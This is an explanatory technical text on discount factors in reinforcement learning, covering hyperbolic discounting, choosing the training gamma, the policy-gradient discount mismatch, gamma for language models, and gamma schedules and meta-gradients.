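The investment task shows why the best action changes with time. Spending earns 0.1 per unit of time, while investing adds 0.1 to the bank balance, which pays interest at a rate i that varies randomly between 0 and 1. With the prior from the example, the agent's expected remaining lifetime at time t is (1 + t)/2. If we ignore the upper limit on the balance, each unit invested is worth i(1 + t)/2 in future interest. Investing is better once this exceeds 1, which at an interest rate of 0.5 is after t = 3.

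For comparison, Schultheis and colleagues trained an exponential agent with a constant hazard of 3. Its expected remaining lifetime is always 1/3, so a unit invested is worth at most 1/3 and the agent should never invest.

Schultheis and colleagues also tried to infer the discount function from an agent's choices. When an agent switches actions, both actions have the same value, so the method looks for the α and β that make the values equal at the observed switching times. One switch isn't enough to identify both parameters. In the simplified calculation, a switch at t = 3 with an interest rate of 0.5 fits both α = 3, β = 1 and α = 4, β = 3. A second switch at t = 7 with an interest rate of 0.25 fits only the first pair.

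Schultheis and colleagues tested this on switching times from simulated agents, with noise added. The mismatch between the two values was small near the true parameters, and the gradients mostly pointed towards them. This is evidence that the method can work when the reward function is known and the observed agent acts optimally. People may not act optimally, and Schultheis and colleagues leave human experiments to later work.

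### Value heads with changing weights

Moghimi and colleagues adapt the value heads so that an agent can learn a committed policy without a model. If w_i is the starting weight of the head with discount factor γ_i, its weight at step n becomes

w_i(n) = w_i γ_i^n / d(n)

In the stop-or-go example, the two weights start equal, then become 0.357 and 0.643 at step 1 and 0.003 and 0.997 at step 10. At step 1 the heads' values for waiting are 0.25 and 1.458, so the combined value is 1.027, the same value the recursion gives. Moghimi explains in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that fixed weights reset the agent's "time zero" at every step. Bayes' rule gives the same changing weights for an agent that treats gamma as an unknown chance of surviving each step and has survived n steps.

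Changing the weights isn't enough, because they are still equal at the start. If the heads estimated returns for different future actions, the value of going would again be 0.906. The heads have to estimate returns for one shared policy, as Moghimi and colleagues' formula requires. Since that policy depends on the time, the heads' values do too.

### A finite horizon and attitudes to risk

Moghimi and colleagues prove that if the horizon is finite and known, working backwards from the last step gives the policy that is best as judged from the first step. Their theorem covers every discount function whose weights are positive and never increase. It also covers goals other than the highest expected return, as long as replacing each possible outcome of a gamble with one that is at least as good never makes the gamble worse.

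The best action for a risk-sensitive agent can depend on the rewards it has already received. Moghimi and colleagues therefore add a "stock" to the state, which is the discounted sum of past rewards divided by the current weight. If the stop-or-go agent had received a reward of 1 at step 0, its stock at step 1 would be 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. Adding the remaining return to the stock and multiplying by 0.7 gives the total return from step 0. An agent that only maximizes expected return doesn't need the stock, because past rewards add the same amount to every option.

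In an example of the method, an agent must choose one of six targets on a grid. The example compares exponential discounting (gamma = 0.8) with hyperbolic discounting (k = 1) for three attitudes to risk. Each of the six combinations of discounting and risk attitude has a different best target.

| Steps until the reward | Equally likely payoffs | Best target for an agent that is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | risk-neutral and hyperbolic |
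| 3 | 70 or 0 | risk-neutral and exponential |
| 5 | 40 or 10 | mildly risk-averse and exponential |
| 7 | 20 for certain | strongly risk-averse and exponential |
| 9 | 70 or 20 | mildly risk-averse and hyperbolic |
| 11 | 40 or 30 | strongly risk-averse and hyperbolic |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target but makes the risk-averse agents wait longer. The hyperbolic weight halves in the first step, which favours the nearest gamble. After the fourth step it falls by less than 20 per cent per step, so waiting for a safer payoff reduces its discounted value by less than under exponential discounting.

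### Tasks without an end

An endless task has no last step to work backwards from, and under hyperbolic discounting the per-step discount factor f(n) approaches 1, so values may be infinite. Moghimi and colleagues suggest an upper limit on f(n). With k = 1 and a limit of 0.99, the weights are hyperbolic for the first 98 steps and exponential from then on. An agent that maximizes expected return can use a stationary policy after the switch to exponential weights, then find the earlier actions by working backwards from the switch.

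A risk-averse agent can do almost the same, because late rewards have such small weights that gambles on them hardly affect the total. For one common measure of risk, Moghimi and colleagues prove that ignoring risk after the switch costs at most

c × (range of rewards)² × D²/8

where c is the strength of the risk aversion and D is the sum of all the weights from the switch onwards. For the power weights 1/(1 + t)², a switch at step 100 makes D about 0.005. With c and the range both at 1, the bound is then about 0.000003.

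The bound is much weaker for plain hyperbolic weights, which do not have the finite sum the paper requires. With k = 1, D is about 1 whether the switch comes at step 98 or step 998, so the bound stays near 0.13. The bound also does not include the effect of changing the discount function, since it compares the agent only with the best policy under the modified weights. Moghimi and colleagues offer this procedure as a tool for analysis rather than a practical algorithm.

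Their agent with value heads needs no separate limit. Its weights shift towards the head with the highest gamma, so f(n) approaches that gamma, which is below 1.

### Results on Atari

Moghimi and colleagues compared this agent with a version that kept the weights fixed, as Fedus and colleagues had done. They trained both on 50 Atari games with the same hyperbolic discount function, using three runs per game and 40 million frames per run, a fifth of the usual amount. The agent with changing weights did better on 39 of the 50 games. Its average improvement was 39.89 per cent and its median improvement was 18.14 per cent, so a few large gains raised the average.

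The new agent also has a clock, which could help it in other ways. To check this, Moghimi and colleagues gave the clock to an agent that kept the inconsistent objective, and their method still performed considerably better. They conclude that the improvement comes from pursuing one consistent goal.

A longer horizon might also contribute. Atari scores don't discount later points, and changing weights make an agent more far-sighted as a game goes on. In the stop-or-go example, the effective horizon grows from 6 steps to almost 10 with changing weights but stays at 6 with fixed weights. Fedus and colleagues' results count somewhat against this explanation, because acting only on the highest gamma did no better than fixed hyperbolic weights on their 19 games.

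The 39.89 per cent figure comes from comparing two hyperbolic agents, so it isn't evidence that hyperbolic discounting beats exponential discounting on Atari. The finite-horizon theorem doesn't guarantee the result either, because the agent approximates both the discount function and the values.

### Choosing actions without a value function

Ko and Huh avoid the Bellman recursion altogether. Their method is based on the maximum principle of the mathematician Lev Pontryagin, which judges an action by its immediate reward and by how it changes the state. To compare the two, the agent needs to know how much its return would rise if the state changed slightly. This quantity is the costate, p. If actions don't affect the random fluctuations, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

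R(x, a) + p × b(x, a)

where b is again the speed at which the action moves the state.

In the first stage, a neural network learns a rough policy by adjusting its actions to raise the returns in simulated runs. In the second, the agent uses this policy only to estimate p. It simulates many runs of the policy from its current state and time, differentiates each return with respect to the current state, and averages the results. It then solves for the best action.

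Suppose an agent has 100 litres of water for the next nine hours, and its reward per hour is the logarithm of the rate at which it uses water. It discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per hour, and its rough policy uses water in proportion to how much is left. Under that policy, one extra litre now would raise the rate of use by 1 per cent at every later moment, which adds about 0.01 to the reward per hour. The discount weights over the nine hours add up to ln 10, or about 2.3, so the extra litre is worth about 0.023. The agent then chooses the rate u that maximizes ln u - 0.023u, which is about 43 litres per hour.

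Here any rough policy of this form gives the same p, but in most tasks p depends on what the rough policy does later. Ko and Huh prove that the final actions are close to the exact solution if the rough policy already nearly satisfies the maximum principle and both the estimates of p and the search for the best action are accurate. The guarantee is therefore weak if the first stage goes badly.

Ko and Huh report that their method was more accurate and stable than existing methods on problems with several dimensions and non-exponential discounts, including some on which the other methods diverged. They argue that methods like collocation can learn accurate values but inaccurate slopes, which matter for choosing actions. For example, an error of 0.01 × sin(100x) changes the value by at most 0.01 but the slope by up to 1.

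The method needs a finite horizon, a clock, and a simulator or learned model that the agent can differentiate. The last requirement rules out many games, because a small change in the state may have no effect or a sudden one. The agent also has to simulate many runs for every decision, unless the designer trains another network to imitate the resulting actions.

With plain hyperbolic weights that restart at each decision, the method searches for an equilibrium policy. If the designer instead fixes the weights at the start, the discounting is multiplicative and the method searches for the committed policy.

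## Choosing gamma as a training setting

Most designers train with exponential discounting even when they judge the results without it. For example, an Atari score counts every point equally, no matter when the player earns it, but DQN usually trains with a gamma of 0.99. It helps to distinguish the evaluation gamma, which the designer uses to judge the finished policy, from the training gamma, which the learning algorithm uses. The training gamma is often lower, and this sometimes produces a better policy even when judged by the evaluation gamma.

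### What a lower gamma gains and loses

Suppose every reward includes independent random noise with a variance of 1. The table shows how much noise the return contains, how many passes over all the states a planner may need to cut its error to 1 per cent, and how much a late reward counts.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the return | 5.3 | 50 | 500 |
| Passes needed | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |
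| Weight on a reward 500 steps away | below 10⁻²² | 0.0066 | 0.61 |

The variance is 1/(1 - γ²), which grows as gamma rises. The gap in return between a good action and a bad one often stays the same, so the added noise makes it harder to detect. The number of passes grows because each application of the Bellman equation is only guaranteed to reduce the largest error to gamma times its previous value. The last row shows the drawback of a low gamma. At 0.99, a reward of 100 that is 500 steps away is worth less than an immediate reward of 1.

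A lower gamma can also stop an agent from overfitting, which means fitting accidents in its data that don't hold in the real task. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that estimates a model of its environment from data and then plans as if the model were correct. Let γ_e be the evaluation gamma, γ the training gamma and R the largest possible reward. If rewards are known and never negative, then with probability at least 1 - δ the policy's loss in any state is at most

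R [ 1/(1 - γ_e) - 1/(1 - γ) ] + 2R/(1 - γ)² × √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and Π the number of policies that could be optimal under γ. The part in square brackets is the difference between the sums of the two sets of weights. It represents the value left out by using the lower γ, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_e. The rest is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. This loss grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

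For a task with 10 states, 2 actions and rewards of at most 1, Π is at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With γ_e at 0.99 and δ at 0.05, the bound is lowest at a γ of 0.9 when n is about 10,900, and at 0.98 when n is about 272,000. The horizon that minimizes the bound grows with the square root of the amount of data. But at n = 10,900 the lowest bound is 95, close to the maximum possible loss of 100 in this task. The bound therefore explains why an intermediate gamma can be best, but it is far too loose for choosing one.

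### Planning with a poor model

Jiang and colleagues also show how gamma limits Π. When gamma is 0, only one policy can be optimal, the one that always takes the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties). Raising gamma never removes a policy from Π. To prove this, they slow the environment down by adding a chance that the agent stays where it is at each step. If that chance is 89 per cent, policies rank the same at a gamma of 0.9 as they did at 0.5 in the original environment. Any policy that is optimal in some environment at 0.5 is therefore optimal at 0.9 in the slower version of that environment. For a gamma close enough to 1, at least A^(S - 2) policies can be optimal, provided the highest reward isn't available in every state.

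An experiment tested the prediction on 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions, where policies were evaluated with a gamma of 0.99. The agent planned using data from 5 to 50 runs of random actions, each 10 steps long. The best training gamma rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 on average. Planning with the evaluation gamma therefore gave worse policies, even though computing time was not limited.

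A similar pattern appeared when the model was accurate but the planner could only sample it. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a planner that simulates many possible futures from the current state, on a task in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps, yet the best search depth was always below 20. The best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

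When a planner can solve an accurate model exactly, a shorter horizon saves computation but can't improve the policy. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from shortening the horizon in this case.

A designer with a fixed set of data can choose gamma by cross-validation. The designer splits the data into three parts, builds a model from two of them and finds the best policy under each candidate gamma. The designer then builds a second model from the third part and uses it to score each policy under the evaluation gamma. This is repeated with each part held out in turn, and the gamma with the highest average score is chosen. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this method performed nearly as well as the best of three fixed gammas (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) at every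 amount of data. The method is biased when the held-out part is small, because a model built from a few transitions looks less random than the real environment and may favour a short-sighted policy.

### Tetris and approximate values

*Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (Petrik and Scherrer, 2008) reports a large benefit from a low gamma in Tetris, where the player scores by completing lines of blocks. Every line counts equally, so the evaluation gamma is 1. The agent estimated values as weighted sums of board features. It cleared about 4,000 lines per game with a training gamma of 1, and slightly more than 20,000 with a training gamma between 0.84 and 0.88.

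Petrik and Scherrer first looked for an explanation in the standard error bounds. As in Jiang and colleagues' formula, one part of the loss comes from ignoring late rewards, but here the other part comes from approximating the values. In one example, with γ_e at 0.9 and rewards of up to 10, the combined bound is 180 at a training gamma of 0.9 and 69 at 0.77. But no policy in that task can lose more than 100, so a bound of 180 is uninformative. They prove that these bounds greatly exaggerate the approximation error near gamma = 1, and conclude that the bounds can't fully account for the improvement.

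Their other explanation is that Tetris rewards are sparse. The board is 10 squares wide and each piece covers 4, so a player completes a line about once every 2.5 pieces. Approximation errors can arise at every step, so a lower gamma removes more error than reward. This explanation holds only if the errors are large. If the true gamma is taken to be 0.99, their formula predicts a benefit from a lower training gamma when approximation can cause a loss of at least 40 per cent of the highest possible value.

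### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation means deliberately limiting how closely a learner fits its data, usually by penalising large numbers in the formula it learns. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that lowering gamma in temporal-difference learning is equivalent to adding such a penalty. The learner's error can be rewritten as

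r + γ v(s′) - v(s) = (γ/γ_e) [ (γ_e/γ) r + γ_e v(s′) - v(s) - ((γ_e - γ)/γ) v(s) ]

The square brackets contain the ordinary error under the evaluation gamma, with slightly larger rewards and one extra term. The extra term pulls v(s) towards zero, as a penalty of λ v(s)² would, where λ = (γ_e - γ)/(2γ). The factor in front of the brackets only reduces the learning rate. For example, if the evaluation gamma is 0.99, training at 0.9 is the same as training at 0.99 with rewards 10 per cent larger, a learning rate 9 per cent lower and a penalty of 0.05 v(s)².

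The learner applies the penalty each time it updates a state, so states that are rare in the data get little regularisation, and the method should help less when the data covers the states unevenly. Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random tasks on a four-by-four grid. Lowering gamma reduced the error most when the data was limited and covered the states evenly. It also helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, because a short run then represents the whole task poorly. An ordinary penalty on the learned parameters worked about as well.

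Amit and colleagues trained TD3 on simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps, with 20 runs per setting, and judged it by undiscounted reward. A gamma of about 0.99 was best at 200,000 steps, and lower values usually did better with less data. Results differed a lot between robots, and the ordinary penalty sometimes helped more than a lower gamma and sometimes less. Amit and colleagues therefore still recommend trying several gammas for each task and amount of data.

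### Why low gammas often fail

Agents with neural networks often stop working when gamma is too low, which limits how far a designer with little data can lower it. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) investigates why, using a row of 50 states with a reward for leaving at the left end. Going left is optimal in every state for every gamma above 0, so short-sightedness can't be the cause of failure on this task.

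An agent with a separate value for each state learned to go left under every gamma tested. When neighbouring states shared features, the agent failed once gamma fell below a threshold, and wider sharing raised the threshold. A low gamma shrinks the difference in value between the two actions, but the size of that difference doesn't seem to explain the failure, because multiplying all rewards by 100 didn't help. Its size relative to the values themselves doesn't seem to explain the failure either, because adding 100 to every value did no harm.

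Van Seijen and colleagues propose that the problem is how much the difference varies between states. If moves always succeed, a wrong move delays the reward of 1 by two steps.

| Steps from the reward | Difference at γ = 0.99 | Difference at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.0000000000014 |

With gamma at 0.99, a network that makes errors of similar size everywhere can still rank the actions correctly in all the states. With gamma at 0.5, an error of 0.001 is harmless in a state close to the reward, but 40 steps away it is larger than the difference between the actions' values, so the network can't reliably identify the right action.

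Their solution is to learn the logarithm of the value. One wrong move multiplies the value by γ², so it lowers the logarithm by the same amount in every state, 1.39 when γ is 0.5. The full method adds a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero and learns separate values for positive and negative rewards. Averaging logarithms also underestimates the value of random rewards. If a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 100, it gives a value of 10 instead of 50.5, so the agent does part of the averaging before it takes the logarithm.

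The new method learned to go left at every gamma tested. Van Seijen and colleagues then added it to DQN and tuned gamma on six Atari games. The best value was 0.96, which gives an effective horizon of 25 steps, compared with 0.99 and 100 steps for ordinary DQN. The new agent performed strongly across 55 games, but gammas of 0.5 and 0.1 still gave no improvement on the six tuning games.

This seems to conflict with Petrik and Scherrer's argument that a low gamma suits sparse rewards, but rewards are much sparser in the row task than in Tetris. Gammas of 0.84 to 0.88 give an effective horizon of 6 to 8 Tetris pieces, in which a player can still expect to clear two or three lines. In the row task, the only reward can be 50 steps away.

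A low gamma can be better even for an agent that learns perfectly, if the designer judges it over a limited time. In an example from van Seijen and colleagues, the agent has 12 steps to collect a large object and a small one. With a high gamma, it goes for the large object first and runs out of time before reaching the small one. It collects both with a low gamma because it starts with the small one, which is nearby.

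### The missing factor in policy-gradient code

Policy-gradient methods change the policy in the direction that raises the expected return. Most of them are actor-critic methods, in which the policy is the actor and the critic is a learned value function. Write g(n) for the adjustment that makes the action at step n more likely, and q(n) for that action's discounted value. The gradient of the discounted return from the start of an episode is

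E[ Σ_n γ^n g(n) q(n) ]

Most programs leave out γ^n and use

E[ Σ_n g(n) q(n) ]

They still discount inside q(n), so each action gets credit mainly for the rewards soon after it, but they give every step of the episode equal weight. With gamma at 0.99, the correct formula gives the action at step 500 a weight of 0.0066, so the agent would learn very little from the later part of an episode.

Philip Thomas pointed out the difference in 2014 but left open whether the common update is the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that in general it isn't the gradient of any function. Their example has two decisions. The agent first continues with probability p₁ or stops. If it continues, it collects a reward of 1 with probability p₂. The discounted return is γp₁p₂, so if the algorithm adjusts the two probabilities directly, the true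 gradient is γp₂ for p₁ and γp₁ for p₂. The common update is also γp₂ for p₁, but it is p₁ for p₂.

If this update were the gradient of an objective, raising both probabilities from 0 to 1 would produce the same total gain in either order. The first increase always gains nothing, because the other probability is still 0. The second gains 1 if it raises p₂ but only γ if it raises p₁. For any γ other than 1, the totals differ, so the update is not the gradient of any objective.

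The common update can also lead to the worst possible policy. Nota and Thomas show this in another example, where gamma is 0 and the agent can't tell its states apart, so one probability controls all its choices.

| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | +1 | -2 | +100 | 99 |
| Always B | -1 | +2 | -100 | -99 |

With gamma at 0, the discounted return is the first reward alone, so A is better with or without discounting. The correct formula gives the second step no weight and moves the agent towards A. The common update gives both steps full weight, so B's advantage of 4 at the second step outweighs A's advantage of 2 at the first, and the agent learns to choose B. Nota and Thomas used a gamma of 0 for simplicity and say that similar failures can occur in long tasks at 0.99.

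They also reviewed eight popular algorithms, including PPO, SAC and TD3. All eight leave out the factor, but only one of the original papers mentions the omission, and two make false claims about the gradient. The proof covers only the plain update. PPO and SAC change the update in other ways, so the proof doesn't show that they fail, and in practice they often work well.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common policy gradient update, which weights all steps equally, as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. Under this interpretation, the equal weights are correct and the only error comes from the discounted critic. The mismatch between the two is then another case of training with a lower gamma than the one used for evaluation.

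### Why a discounted critic helps

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) tested this case with PPO on simulated robots. They judged results by undiscounted reward and gave every step equal weight. They tried five gammas for the critic, from 0.95 to 1, with 30 runs each. The best gamma was always below 1.

Lower variance only partly explained why a gamma below 1 worked better. When Zhang and colleagues trained the critic on single steps instead of whole returns, which makes its targets less noisy, a gamma below 1 was still better. They then averaged each target over several sampled next states, which should reduce the noise further. This did little harm with gamma at 0.99 but made results much worse on four of six tasks with gamma at 1. The critic had not trained on the extra states, so its estimates for them were probably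 poor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that values over a long horizon are harder for a network to learn in a way that generalizes to new states.

They also considered designers who do want a high discounted return. Their experiments suggest that leaving out γ^n can still help in that case, because learning from late steps improves the network's features. But when they reversed the sign of all rewards after a certain step, the correct formula, which includes γ^n, did better, because late experience was then misleading about the early steps, which matter most for a discounted return.

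### Robots, games and language models

A gamma of 0.99 is the usual starting point in robotics and games. Amit and colleagues describe it as common practice for simulated robots, and it usually outperformed 0.999 in Wan and colleagues' 2025 experiments on continuing tasks. Because the horizon is measured in steps, a designer who doubles a robot's control rate has to raise gamma from 0.99 to √0.99, or about 0.995, to keep the same horizon in seconds.

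Language models need a different gamma because their episodes can have thousands of steps. In most reinforcement learning for language models, each step produces one token (a word or part of a word), and the only reward comes when the answer is complete. The table shows how much discounting reduces this reward over an answer of 10,000 tokens.

| Gamma | Weight for the first token | Tokens with a weight of at least 1% |
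|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.00005 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 0.37 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

Suppose a language model writes a 10,000-token answer and receives a reward only at the end. With gamma at 0.99, the first 95 per cent of the answer gets almost no credit, so training would barely correct a wrong choice of method in the opening lines. For the first token to get half as much credit as the last, gamma must be about 0.99993.

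Many developers therefore set gamma to 1. Every answer ends, so the return stays finite, and the policy-gradient mismatch disappears because γ^n is always 1. Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), an open project that trains reasoning models with PPO, uses this setting. Group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, has no critic. In its standard form with a single final reward, it compares several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same credit, which is equivalent to a gamma of 1. The drawback is that mistaken steps in a correct answer get as much credit as useful ones, so training needs many answers to distinguish the two.

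Besides gamma (γ), PPO usually has another parameter, λ, that makes credit fade. It controls how far the actor relies on later rewards instead of the critic's estimates. Errors t steps ahead have a weight of (γλ)^t. With gamma at 1 and λ at 0.95, these weights add up to only 20, so the early tokens depend on the critic to pass the final reward back. Open-Reasoner-Zero sets both gamma and λ to 1.

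For a model that holds conversations or uses tools, a designer may count each turn as a step. In a task of 20 turns, a gamma of 0.99 per turn gives the final reward a weight of 0.83 at the first turn. The same gamma applied per token would shrink the weight by a factor of about 500 million over a single turn of 2,000 tokens. A designer who copies a gamma from another project therefore has to check what that project counts as a step. A gamma below 1 can also be deliberate, as in the 2025 work on efficient reasoning, which uses discounting to favour shorter answers. The discount is then part of the goal, so an evaluation of the model should include it.

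### Signs of a badly chosen gamma

The symptoms below can have other causes, so the designer should change gamma alone and compare several runs.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes small early rewards and misses a large late one | The late reward has almost no weight | Compute γ^t for its delay, then raise gamma |
| The agent acts well near the reward and almost at random far from it | Differences between actions vary too much across states | Raise gamma or learn logarithmic values |
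| The policy does well in the learned model but badly in the real task | Overfitting to limited data | Lower gamma, add a penalty or collect more data |
| Values are huge and similar in every state, and runs differ widely | Gamma is too high for the learner | Center the rewards first, then lower gamma if needed |
| Performance drops after a change in control rate or step length | The horizon has changed in real time | Rescale gamma to the new step |
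| The goal is discounted, but late steps dominate learning | The update leaves out γ^n | Restore the factor |

Candidate gammas should be chosen so that their horizons grow by a roughly constant factor, rather than spaced evenly in gamma. The values 0.9, 0.97, 0.99, 0.997 and 0.999 give horizons of about 10, 33, 100, 333 and 1,000 steps, while 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 cover only 20 to 100. The designer should compare the finished policies by their returns under the evaluation gamma, because each training gamma puts the learned values on a different scale. The best training gamma may also change as the agent collects more data, which is one reason to adjust it during training.

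## Changing gamma during training or during an agent's life

The best training gamma usually rises with the amount of data, so a designer may want to start with a low gamma and raise it as the agent learns. In such a training schedule, gamma changes between updates, but the task stays the same and the designer judges only the finished policy. The term "discount schedule" can also refer to gamma changing while the agent does its job. If a delivery robot's gamma falls from 0.95 to 0.9 halfway through a trip, its goal has changed and it may turn around.

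### Raising gamma step by step

Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch recommended in 1997 that designers start with a gamma of 0 and raise it each time learning is somewhat successful. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a more gradual version with DQN on Atari games. After every 250,000 steps they set

γ(new) = 1 - 0.98 (1 - γ(old))

Each increase lengthens the effective horizon by about 2 per cent. Gamma reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, or 80 increases, so it must have started at about 0.95. The horizon therefore grew from about 20 steps to 100. In some runs the learning rate also fell by 2 per cent at each increase, starting from twice DQN's usual rate. The table gives average scores.

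| Game | Fixed γ, 20M steps | Rising γ, 20M steps | Fixed γ, 50M steps | Rising γ, 50M steps | Rising γ and falling learning rate, 50M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
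| Space Invaders | – | – | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

Raising gamma mainly made learning faster. In Q*bert, the agent with a rising gamma scored as much after 20 million steps as the fixed-gamma agent did after 50 million. After 50 million steps, however, the agent with only a rising gamma was slightly behind the fixed-gamma agent on three of the six games. Raising gamma while lowering the learning rate gave the best scores on all six, but François-Lavet and colleagues report no runs with a falling learning rate and a fixed gamma, so the learning rate might account for much of the improvement.

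The Seaquest average for a rising gamma combines two runs that scored over 11,000 after 20 million steps with three that scored about 2,580, less than any run with a fixed gamma. François-Lavet and colleagues suggest that a low gamma reduces exploration, so an agent can get stuck in a poor strategy early on. When they let gamma continue rising past 0.99 in Q*bert and Seaquest, scores fell sharply and the network greatly overestimated its values.

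Later agents also raised gamma during training. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) describes BBF, an Atari agent that learns from a small amount of play. Its gamma rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends the horizon from about 33 steps to 333 and works better than a fixed value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls BBF the best agent on its benchmark at the time, but ranks the rising gamma seventh in importance among BBF's techniques, behind changes such as a larger network and more frequent updates.

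### Longer horizons in Dota 2

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, also trained with a lengthening horizon. Its developers measured the horizon in game time as T/(1 - γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between the agent's decisions. Over ten months they raised gamma from 0.9978 to 0.9998, which lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 840.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by OpenAI's Dota team, reports a direct test of changing the horizon during training. The team took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several horizons. Longer horizons gave a higher win rate against the original agent, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller. The test didn't include agents trained from scratch with a long horizon, so it is evidence that a skilled agent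 can use a longer horizon, but not that starting with a short one is better.

The team later trained a second agent, Rerun, on the final version of the game. They doubled its horizon from 180 to 360 seconds after about 20 days and planned to raise it later to 840. Rerun was winning over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five before they did so, and they concluded that the increase to 840 seconds was not important.

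Long horizons still make learning harder in more recent work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains an agent to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm while it runs. Of the fixed gammas tested, the larger ones made planning far ahead easier but learning less stable.

### Learning gamma with meta-gradients

A schedule fixed in advance can't respond to how well the agent is learning. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent adjust gamma by trial. Each adjustment has four steps:

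1. The agent updates its network on one batch of experience, using returns discounted by the current gamma.
2. It calculates how a slightly higher gamma would have changed the updated network.
3. It tests the updated network on a second batch, using returns discounted by a separate, fixed gamma, γ′. It then calculates how a small change in the network would affect the result.
4. It multiplies the two calculations to estimate how a higher gamma would have affected the test result, then moves gamma slightly in the better direction.

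If θ′ stands for the updated network's parameters and J for its error on the test, the last step uses the chain rule:

dJ/dγ = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dγ

For example, suppose the network consists of one number θ, the value of a state, which is currently 5. The agent collects a reward of 1 and reaches a state with a stored value of 10. With gamma at 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the value from 5 to θ′ = 5.5. A small increase in gamma would have raised θ′ by 0.1 × 10 = 1 times that increase, so dθ′/dγ is 1.

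Now suppose the return in the second batch, discounted by γ′, is 12. The squared error is (12 - 5.5)², and its derivative with respect to the value is -2 × 6.5 = -13. Multiplying this by 1, the derivative of the value with respect to gamma, gives -13, so a higher gamma would have reduced the error. If the step size for gamma is 0.001, gamma rises from 0.9 to 0.913. Gamma would have fallen if the second return had been less than 5.5.

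Gamma has to be fixed for the test because otherwise the agent could improve its result by making the test easier. If the agent set gamma to 0, for example, a network that always predicts 0 would have almost no error in a game where most rewards are 0, but the network would be useless for planning.

Xu and colleagues set γ′ to 1 in their small prediction tasks and to 0.99 or 0.995 on Atari. They added the method to IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that trains on many copies of a game at once, and ran it on 57 games. The table shows median scores as a percentage of human performance. The gamma in each column heading is the training gamma for the first row and γ′ for the other two. The agents in the last row also learned λ, which plays much the same role here as in PPO.

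| | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Standard starts, 0.99 | Standard starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gamma | 144 | 212 | 192 | 257 |
| Learned gamma | 233 | 268 | 281 | 276 |
| Learned gamma and λ | 222 | 293 | 243 | 288 |

Learning gamma improved the median in every column. Raising the fixed gamma from 0.99 to 0.995 also improved it by 65 to 68 points, and learning gamma added only 19 points over a fixed gamma of 0.995 with standard starts. The method therefore helps most when the designer has chosen a poor gamma. The designer must still choose γ′, and both tested values only approximate the real goal because Atari scores are undiscounted.

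A changing gamma creates a further problem, because the network's values estimate returns under older gammas. Xu and colleagues addressed this by giving the network the current gamma as an input. Without that input, the median score for human starts with γ′ at 0.995 was 183, compared with 212 for a fixed gamma.

The Atari agents also considered only the immediate effect of gamma on the latest update, so a gamma that slows learning now but helps later would look bad. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that tracking the effect over several updates can work better. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) uses meta-gradients to learn the whole formula for the update target.

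### Agent57's choice among gammas

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) chooses gamma with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which works best. Each of the 32 options pairs a gamma between 0.99 and 0.9999 with a weight on a bonus for exploring new situations. At the start of each episode, the bandit picks a pair, which the agent uses for the whole episode. The bandit then records the undiscounted score, without the bonus.

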